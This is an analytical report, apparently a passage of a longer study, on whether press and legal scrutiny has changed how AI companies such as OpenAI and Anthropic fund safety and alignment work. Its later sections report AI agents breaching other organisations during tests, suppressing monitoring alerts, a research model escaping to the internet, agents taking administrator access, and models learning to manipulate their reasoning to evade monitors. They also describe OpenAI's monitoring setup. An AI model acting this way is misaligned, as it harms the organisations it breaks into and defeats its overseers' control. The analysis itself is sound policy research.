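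### The Preparedness dispute

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness. In July its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after about two years in the post. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Wired reported all this on 10 July, according to Stan (2026). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* also notes that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

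The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its duties, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then, and OpenAI did not dispute that it had reassigned the duties.

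The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. They differ partly over whether to call several leaders in different groups who report to one executive a team. OpenAI's statement could be true whether or not the company cut the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Preparedness had 30 people in June. If all 30 still do the same work in September under the new leaders, OpenAI has cut nothing. If only ten do, and the other 20 now work only on products, it has cut the work by two thirds.

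The company's comments of April 2025 make the question even harder to answer. If several teams already shared the preparedness work at that point, OpenAI may have brought it back together before hiring Scandinaro. Or the team that the Financial Times reported closed may have been little more than a head and some coordinators. Outsiders would need to know how many people worked full-time on preparedness before and after July, and who could stop a release, but neither the report nor the denial established either.

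OpenAI's behaviour in early August is some evidence in its favour. After the reported break-up, it still concluded that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability and paused part of the work, so somebody there evidently still had the authority to do that. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would do the same in a less clear-cut case, with a launch a week away.

News outlets handled the denial differently. The Next Web added it above the original article, which it left unchanged, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. ETV Bharat, an Indian outlet that had initially reported a shutdown, changed its headline to *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, presents the closure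 as fact. A researcher counting safety-team closures will get a different total depending on which of these pages they find.

The coverage was useful in identifying Jain as the executive responsible for the work, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed. Reporters and regulators now know whom to ask. In the terms used earlier, p was high, because the change became public within about two weeks. The argument was over q, which OpenAI could contest without publishing any staff numbers.

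### Beside the engineers or in a team of their own

Companies that disperse safety teams argue that safety staff can do more when they work beside the engineers who build the models. Safety staff then hear about a design while it is still easy to change, and they understand the system better than a reviewer who sees it a week before launch. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* accepted that this made some sense, although it said Meta had gutted the team. Other employees can also send warnings to a central team and then forget them.

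Microsoft's ethics team shows that a dedicated team can be weak. It warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy the style of living artists, and it suggested blocking their names from requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. The company says it changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Superalignment, also a dedicated team, couldn't get the chips it was promised.

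Critics of dispersal reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and a say in the company's decisions, as Axios noted. It also gives researchers a manager who doesn't have a product to launch. For example, a safety researcher in the group building a coding agent might find a flaw that would take two weeks to fix. She would have to report it to the person whose deadline it threatens, who may also decide her bonus. On a separate team, she would report it to someone whose job is to take such flaws seriously. OpenAI's current structure is in between, since the leaders of the preparedness work report to a head of safety, but the executive above the safety teams is also responsible for research.

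OpenAI also disperses teams that do not work on safety. Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the staff into wider research and product groups, saying this would speed up progress. This makes it more believable that OpenAI simply prefers to organise itself this way. But OpenAI could cite evidence that its general models handle robotics tasks well. In one simulation study by Nvidia, an agent based on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51% for the leading specialised models. No company has published a similar comparison of safety work before and after a dispersal.

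The argument for dispersing safety staff among product teams is strongest for work that a product needs anyway, such as filters and pre-release tests, and weakest for long-term alignment research. No product team needs the results of that research for its next launch, and the researchers' new colleagues will always have more urgent work for them. A company could keep a central team for the long-term work and place other safety staff with the engineers. Microsoft seemed to offer roughly this in October 2022, when it moved most of its ethics team and kept a small core, but it eliminated the core five months later.

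Dispersal also makes later cuts harder to see, even if the company means well. If 30 safety researchers are spread across six product groups, each group can move one of them to other work every few months without any team disappearing. To learn whether a dispersal was a cut, outsiders should therefore ask again after a year how many of the people who moved still do safety work and whether they have the chips for it. Brundage's message made this check a little easier by naming two destinations for his team's work, which is more detail than most companies give.

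### Reductions without a closure

Reporters can identify the closure of a named team more easily than a budget cut or the gradual loss of staff. Transformer counted ten contributors, excluding those in administration and communications, in a December 2023 announcement of grants linked to Superalignment. Only three still worked at OpenAI in mid-May 2024. That August, Fortune (2024) published a list of departures that included one of those three, Collin Burns, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Each of these people could have left for personal reasons, and OpenAI never had to announce a reduction.

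Four of the table's six rows concern OpenAI, but this doesn't show that OpenAI has cut more than its rivals. It is the best-known AI company, many of its former employees speak publicly, and reporters follow its reorganisations closely. Axios mentioned in 2024 that Google had also scattered members of its safety and responsibility teams, but that reorganisation drew far less attention. A company that never creates a safety team avoids reports of closing one, and xAI had hardly any team to close, with only two or three safety staff by Olson's count.

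Press coverage of closures can also lead a company to keep a safety team in name only. Business Insider called Meta's Responsible AI group a "shell of a team" after a restructuring earlier in 2023, but wider coverage came that November, when Meta dispersed the group's remaining members. An executive who noticed this might keep a small safety team with a manager and very little work rather than close it.

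## What exposure has cost the companies

Bad press harms a company only when people respond by withholding their work or money, or by using legal powers against it. So far, employees are the only group known to have reacted to the cuts in safety work themselves. Regulators and courts have mostly acted after a harmful incident. Customers and investors have not visibly punished a company for either the cuts or the incidents.

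### Staff and recruits

Employees can resign over a cut, and recruits can turn down a job. A company with a good reputation may also be able to pay less. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, describes how Sam Altman attracted scientists such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei by promising that OpenAI would save the world and remain a non-profit. Researchers took significant pay cuts to join. In an invented example, if 100 researchers each accept $200,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, the company's reputation saves it $20 million a year.

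The same complaint describes Amodei's resignation from OpenAI, which may be the most expensive in the industry. Before OpenAI accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a list of safety demands. Altman agreed to one that would have obliged OpenAI to help any project that achieved artificial general intelligence, even a competitor's. The provision disappeared just before the deal closed, and Altman denied that it had ever existed. Amodei left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Florida, which is suing OpenAI, took much of this history from a New Yorker article, so the complaint gives only one side's version. The quarrel also took place inside the company, so public exposure can't have caused his departure.

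Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI's Superalignment team. John Schulman followed that August, though he wrote that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI. We can't tell from a few well-known cases whether closures made researchers leave faster, and companies don't publish how many candidates turn them down.

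Executives who cut alignment research may not see resignations over the cut as a loss. Suppose a company with 100 alignment researchers moves 20 of them to products, and another 15 resign in protest. If the executives already thought the company was doing too much alignment research, and each researcher costs $1 million a year, the resignations save the company $15 million a year. The protest hurts the executives only if it spreads to the people who build the models.

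OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power they had when they acted together. The board had dismissed Altman for not being candid with it, Microsoft had hired him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and OpenAI had replaced the board. The employees' threat had heavy consequences for the directors who had tried to discipline the chief executive. Many employees also owned shares that would have been worth little if OpenAI had collapsed.

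### Customers

Customers can cancel a subscription or buy from a rival. In mid-August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales projected over a full year) at more than $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. Between those dates, outside investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face breach, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

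If both figures are right, revenue rose by up to three quarters during some of the worst publicity the company has had. The publicity may still have done harm. OpenAI began releasing its Astra model on 3 September, which would probably have increased sales anyway. If the bad news drove away customers worth $5 billion a year, revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, but outsiders would have seen only growth. Many businesses also can't change suppliers in a few weeks, so some losses may come later.

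A better test would compare OpenAI with its rivals among the customers who care most about security, such as banks, before and after July 2026. But even a clear drop would be hard to interpret, because news of the breach and the Preparedness team came within weeks of each other. A bank that left OpenAI that autumn was probably more worried about being hacked than about OpenAI's reporting lines.

The companies evidently believe that a reputation for safety helps them sell. Florida's complaint reproduces advertisements in which OpenAI assures parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and a company would be unlikely to pay for these if it thought customers didn't care about safety. Anthropic, which has made safety central to its public image, had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source quoted by Reuters, though customers may choose it for its models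 rather than its reputation for safety.

If a reputation for safety does attract customers, a company has reason to keep mainly the safety work those customers can see, such as parental controls, and little reason to keep its long-term alignment research.

### Investors

Investors can refuse to put in money or demand a lower price. They had valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion by June 2026, when it confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. On 29 September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That valuation would be more than 60% higher, but it was still under discussion.

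The rise shows only that good news outweighed bad news for investors. A 2% loss in OpenAI's value from legal trouble would be about $28 billion, far more than most fines, but nobody could have seen it in the total. Lawsuits do worry people about to buy shares. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* described Florida's case as an added legal risk for the listing. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that 42 states sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, about a week after it filed its IPO paperwork. Both actions concerned harm to ChatGPT users.

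Some people expect a stock market listing to make cuts more likely, because investors reward companies that keep their spending low and alignment research brings in no revenue. OpenAI called its changes to Preparedness "streamlining" while it was preparing to sell shares, which fits that view. If investors valued a company at 30 times its yearly profit, a cut that saved $100 million a year could add as much as $3 billion to its value, before tax.

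Investors in OpenAI are paying mainly for growth. Few of them would notice a saving of $100 million, which is about 0.14% of $70 billion in revenue. They would care more whether the chips taken from alignment research produced a better model sooner. They would also care about another breach just before the listing, which could delay it or reduce the price. A company that wants to please them therefore has good reason to keep the staff who monitor its agents, and much less reason to keep those who work on problems ten years away.

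### Legislators

New laws can raise a company's costs. California has enacted safety rules for companion chatbots that children use and for toys containing chatbots, though neither law was in force when the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) listed them. In September, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined a bipartisan group of colleagues in asking Congress to regulate large AI models. The group cited cyber incidents at several companies and insiders' warnings about the pace of development.

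Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI the same month, also over the Hugging Face breach. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the three dismissed researchers came closer to defending safety staff, but they couldn't compel an answer.

California lawmakers who want to impose expensive rules on OpenAI and Anthropic also have to consider what the state would lose if the companies expanded elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital for AI that year, half of it linked to the two companies. This money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

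### Regulators

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had their greatest leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when it needed their approval to become a more conventional company. According to Florida's complaint, the Japanese investor SoftBank had put in $40 billion, half of it on condition that OpenAI lift its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. The two states could have delayed or blocked the change, so up to $20 billion of that investment was at risk.

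That September the two states wrote to OpenAI about a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part. OpenAI announced parental controls and other changes the same week. "We leave it to them for the how," Bonta said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), and added that his office was interested in the outcome. A regulator who takes that view will not ask how many alignment researchers a company employs. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, which KQED notes was tied to an agreement with Bonta. The states then lost the chance to block it.

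Most of the official action since then has followed the same pattern.

| Date | Action against OpenAI | Trigger | What officials wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Letter from California and Delaware | Deaths linked to ChatGPT | Information and quick safety improvements |
| June 2026 | Florida's lawsuit | Harm to ChatGPT users | Penalties and changes to the product |
| June 2026 | Subpoena from 42 states | Concerns about harm to ChatGPT users | Records on advertising, health data, minors and flattery by the chatbot |
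| August 2026 | Letter from 15 states | Hugging Face breach | Preservation of all records of the breach |
| August 2026 | Alabama's subpoena | Hugging Face breach | Test records and staff complaints about testing |
| About 1 October 2026 | California's subpoena | Hugging Face breach and other cyber incidents | Answers about incidents and risks |
| November 2026 | California's lawsuit | Hugging Face breach and other cyber incidents | Court-ordered changes, penalties and profits |

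Fifteen states, led by Iowa's attorney general, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its evidence (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* called this the standard first step before litigation. All 15 signatories were Republicans, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI can't expect relief from a change in which party holds these offices.

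The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows what an investigator looks for after a breach. None of its 16 requests is specifically about safety staffing, computing power or team closures. But Alabama does request the names of all employees who raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and every document about those concerns. That would include a complaint that the monitoring team had too few people. The state might therefore learn of a cut that outsiders had missed, but only because OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company.

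The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is a possible exception to the pattern. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted it. Nothing indicates that a cut to alignment research prompted it either.

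So far, companies have faced few consequences when critics object to their safety practices and nobody has been harmed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied this. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure how well a model can act on its own for long periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that OpenAI's written rules did not look ambiguous to him. No penalty is known to have followed.

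### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks. At least eight other states were already suing over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia was also suing, over a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

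California is suing OpenAI on two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). First, it alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models and by letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. Second, it alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs any benefit to society.

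OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Nobody has confirmed 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, though Bonta's statement could give that impression by calling it one of "80 known incidents". The more serious allegations include claims that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

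Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This comes close to accusing OpenAI of neglecting its safety resources, and OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important. But news accounts of the complaint mention no staff numbers or team closures. Its two claims are about what the agents did and what the company told the public, and neither is brought under SB 53. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage anywhere near $1 billion, so an older and more general law may have been easier to use.

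OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had found. The complaint has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But that doesn't settle whether OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published, and says it will keep cooperating with Bonta's office. The state accuses it of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted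 messages.

California also uses OpenAI's own safety publications against it. The complaint cites the company's disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state uses these statements to help show that the company knew the danger. A company's lawyers may see that as a reason to publish less alignment research, or to avoid research likely to produce alarming results. OpenAI had promised in September to disclose incidents even when their significance was unclear, and keeping that promise now carries a legal risk.

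California is asking for a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each could owe up to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it develops and tests models. A court order to change its testing could cost OpenAI more than the penalties if it delayed a major release by several months. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

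### Cuts as evidence after a harm

Florida's lawsuit mentions cuts to OpenAI's alignment research. The state recounts OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, which it misdates to 2022, and alleges that the Superalignment team received only 1–2%, most of it, according to a researcher, on the oldest chips. The lawsuit also mentions that OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and that Leike told the board in an email that OpenAI put products and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third.

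Florida's lawsuit is about the product, not the cuts. The unfair practices it lists include releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and failing to warn users of its dangers. The cuts support Florida's argument that Altman knew the risks and put profit first. Florida wants to hold him personally liable, so the cuts could cost the executive responsible for them as well as the shareholders. The lawsuit came two years after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, and Florida probably would not have sued if nobody had claimed that ChatGPT hurt people.

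The prospect of such lawsuits can deter a cut that makes an incident noticeably more likely. In an invented example, a company could save $100 million by halving its monitoring team. If this raised the chance of a serious breach over the next three years from 5% to 15%, and a breach cost $2 billion in penalties, delays and lost customers, the expected loss would rise by $200 million, and the company should keep the team. If it instead halved its long-term alignment research, the chance of a breach over the same period might rise by only half a percentage point. The expected loss would then rise by $10 million, and the company would go ahead. The larger danger from that cut would come later, perhaps when other executives were in charge.

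## Whether scrutiny has changed what companies spend on alignment

OpenAI and Anthropic both put more effort into safety in the second half of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Most of that effort went into monitoring and security. Neither company has shown that it now spends more on alignment research. Nothing indicates that any of the six teams reported closed or dispersed has returned in its old form.

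| Response | What had come to light | How soon the company acted | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training and widened its monitoring | The attack on Hugging Face; Astra's results in hacking tests | First limits at once, full account four weeks after it disclosed its role | Mostly monitoring and security, some alignment training |
| OpenAI paused training again | A research model's escape to the internet in September | Within days | Security |
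| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing public, only internal test results | Before the press knew | A release decision based on the model's behaviour |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Announced a month after it disclosed the breaches | Security and training |
| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers | Possibly the same breaches | Unknown | Security, reliability and privacy |
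| OpenAI formed a safety committee in 2024 | The end of Superalignment | Within two weeks | Governance; the team did not return |
| OpenAI named the executive in charge of preparedness work | The reported end of the Preparedness team | Within about two days | None; OpenAI denied the report |
| Microsoft and Meta kept their changes | The end of their ethics and responsible AI teams | No reversal known | None known |

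OpenAI's preparedness work came closest to being restored. In April 2025 OpenAI said several teams shared the work, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro to lead a dedicated team. The Next Web noted that he held the post for about five months before the team's reported break-up.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the breaches

OpenAI discovered its agents' activity through a security alert on 19 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began stopping the test runs that day, connected them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

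OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued.

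The more lasting change was to monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. It now requires monitoring whenever reinforcement learning or an evaluation gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. If they find something suspicious, larger automated systems examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

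OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. If the company had 1,000 chips and used 300 to run monitored models, monitoring would take the equivalent of another 60 chips, or 6% of the total. If it used only 100 chips to run monitored models, the share would be 2%. Headlines about a 20% overhead can therefore mislead, and readers can easily confuse the figure with the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised for alignment research in 2023.

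Experts told Fortune that the investigation had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, $15 million is a little more than three hours of revenue. The delays to research may have cost far more, but OpenAI called the cost "great" without giving a figure.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found several. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

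Just before that, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, evidence of misalignment was enough to stop a launch. A staff count cannot show whether such evidence can stop a release. OpenAI did not halt the whole product line, as its *Safety* news page lists safety documentation for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October.

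Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on 19 August that the company didn't think it needed a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both statements can be true, because a company can pause its riskiest environments and keep training in others. Anthropic also reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

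### How much of this was alignment research

The 150 engineers are about 40% as many as the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four companies, but their new work is not alignment research. Better security limits the damage a misaligned model can do but doesn't make it any less misaligned. A software company would invest in reliability and privacy even if nobody had ever worried about alignment.

OpenAI's changes include some alignment work. The company is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. These are sensible responses to the July failures, when agents persisted with tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

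They are also close to the needs of the next model. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what it has been asked, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. He also warns that rewarding good behaviour in training can be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers. Teaching agents not to repeat the behaviour of July may thus do little about behaviour nobody has seen yet. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and says its priority is general techniques.

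The company has not published a figure for the increase. It estimated the cost of monitoring, but wrote only that it was "continuing to invest aggressively" in alignment research. It also reported that it had redirected staff to "security, safety, and alignment", but did not say how many went to each, so very few may have moved to alignment.

### Incidents, lawsuits and customers

The obvious explanation for the increases is that the companies' agents had done something dangerous. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible two days after that, so critical coverage of OpenAI cannot have caused it to begin stopping the tests. Expecting such coverage might have, because Hugging Face could have traced the intrusion to OpenAI on its own.

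Supporters of outside scrutiny can point out that OpenAI did little before the breach. One of its teams had noticed an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, and two employees had told executives that monitoring was inadequate, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring only after the attack was public. By then the harm was also much greater and leaders knew more; OpenAI says the people who handled an earlier security incident in July did not know about the message board. Because these changes and the publicity all came within a few weeks, it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much each contributed to OpenAI's decision.

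The shelved release is easier to explain without scrutiny, because OpenAI had the test results before any reporter did and could have kept quiet and launched the model. But by then several states were investigating the company, and it was preparing to sell shares. An executive who approved the launch would have known that a second breach would look bad.

Legal risk is hard to treat as a separate cause, because it partly results from publicity. Attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach became public, and they would have had nothing to ask about if it had stayed secret. Anthropic faces similar risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models, and that the models could gain access to other organisations' systems. Having put these risks in writing, Anthropic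 has a strong reason to improve its security, regardless of how the press covers its research.

Customers also want agents that stay within their permissions. A bank that lets an agent sort its email doesn't want the agent to look for passwords. This demand could explain the shelved release and Anthropic's transfer of engineers. It explains OpenAI's monitoring of internal training less well, since customers benefit from the monitoring only indirectly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

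The people in charge may have acted because they were worried, rather than because of outside scrutiny. OpenAI says its first pause carried out an existing commitment, but few companies would admit to acting because of bad press, so this is weak evidence. Pachocki's essay is more persuasive because parts of it are awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also called for outside auditors or public bodies to enforce shared safety standards, which suggests that he doesn't expect worry inside the companies to be enough.

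The incidents were probably the main cause of the increases, and scrutiny probably made the response faster and more public. There is some sign that scrutiny affected other companies too. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but it disclosed them nine days after OpenAI admitted its own. OpenAI's news may have prompted Anthropic to check its records, much as press releases about one workplace affected its neighbours in Johnson's study. That would be an effect on disclosure and security. Outsiders would have to establish that spending on alignment research rose before they could credit anyone for it.

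Investor attention may work against the other pressures. thezvi thought Anthropic's share prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. With that much cash, it can afford more alignment researchers. If it doesn't hire them, it is more likely to be reserving chips and engineers for models than saving money.

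### Cuts that never happened

A list of closed teams leaves out cuts that companies considered and then dropped. Suppose executives at several companies discuss ten cuts to alignment research in a year, abandon six because they fear exposure, and carry out four. Outsiders see four cuts and conclude that scrutiny has failed, although it prevented six others. Outsiders would see the same four cuts if executives had discussed only those four and carried them all out.

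The record of visible cuts understates the deterrent effect of scrutiny by an unknown amount. Someone who believes in scrutiny can always claim that there would have been more cuts without it. To test this, researchers would need evidence of abandoned plans, such as budget drafts, board papers or the recollections of people involved in the decisions. The lawsuits against OpenAI might produce some of this evidence. So far, no AI company is known to have dropped a planned cut to alignment research because it feared exposure.

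OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements doesn't count, because that practice was already public and had nothing to do with research resources.

### Companies that attract less coverage

If scrutiny protects alignment research, the companies that reporters watch most closely should do more of it, and they broadly do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more safety papers than Meta, and the Future of Life Institute counted none from xAI. According to EA Crux Project's *AI Alignment Approaches*, an online reference page, the institute found in its summer 2025 index that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) did substantive testing for dangerous capabilities.

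(The same page presents OpenAI's 20% pledge to Superalignment as if the company had kept it. Even a well-publicised exposure does not correct every source that people consult.)

The comparison doesn't show that coverage caused the difference. Anthropic's founders made safety central to the company from the start, and reporters follow its safety work partly for that reason. OpenAI attracts coverage because it makes ChatGPT. xAI has so few safety staff that reporters have little to cover.

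Google DeepMind fits poorly with the theory that outside scrutiny protects alignment research. The scattering of some of Google's safety staff drew far less attention than the closures at OpenAI, yet Google DeepMind has published more safety papers since 2023. Its scientists may want to do this work, and its managers may let them, regardless of press coverage. OpenAI's output doesn't closely follow its coverage either, and has stayed at roughly 9 to 12 papers a year since 2024.

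Meta could be a useful comparison because it too has disclosed that its models got into real organisations' systems during tests. If Meta then raised its alignment spending as much as OpenAI did, with less press attention, the incidents would look like the main cause of the increases. Neither company has published the figures needed for this comparison.

### Moving effort to work outsiders can see

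Companies can respond to scrutiny by doing more of what outsiders notice and less of everything else. OpenAI's safety news page gives some idea of what the company wants noticed. Between 7 October and 9 November 2026, the page listed nine items, including a tool for stopping AI workloads, protections for teenagers, a report on covert influence or fraud operations, and documentation for new models. One item was about detecting misalignment, but none of the nine titles appears to describe research on problems that are years away.

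News pages are a poor sample of research, though. OpenAI publishes informal work separately on its *Alignment Research Blog*, which features a method for choosing the data used to test a model's safety. That work is also close to evaluation, but a few posts cannot show how a company divides its staff.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* gives a more direct account. The company devotes much of its internal effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models, and wants alignment work closely tied to building and releasing those models. It supports independent researchers so they can explore a wider range of ideas. Although one could read this as leaving the long-term work to outsiders, developing methods that still work on much more capable models is long-term research by most definitions. OpenAI is also paying for exploratory work that it could have ignored.

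There is also a good scientific case for monitoring. Pachocki argues that being able to check whether alignment techniques work is arguably more important at present than the techniques themselves, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training. On this view, OpenAI would have expanded its monitoring even if no outsider could see it.

But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading a model's chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. A company that spends heavily on today's monitors and neglects research into replacements could have an excellent record in 2026 but no dependable way to check its models in 2029. This is the most serious way pressure for visible safety work could backfire. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is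 looking for replacements but doesn't say how many people are working on them.

### Dispersing teams under scrutiny

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, about ten days after admitting its role in the Hugging Face breach. If the report is right, scrutiny did not prevent the change, even when outside attention was especially high. It is harder to say whether scrutiny encouraged it, but a company that expects a headline whenever a named safety team shrinks has a reason to stop having named safety teams.

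OpenAI had other reasons to reorganise. The Next Web reported that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the main ChatGPT business, and that the company had shut down its video app, Sora. Sora also received plenty of press coverage, but nobody suggests that OpenAI closed it to avoid scrutiny of its video research. No document or witness has yet shown that any company dispersed a safety team to make later cuts harder to see.

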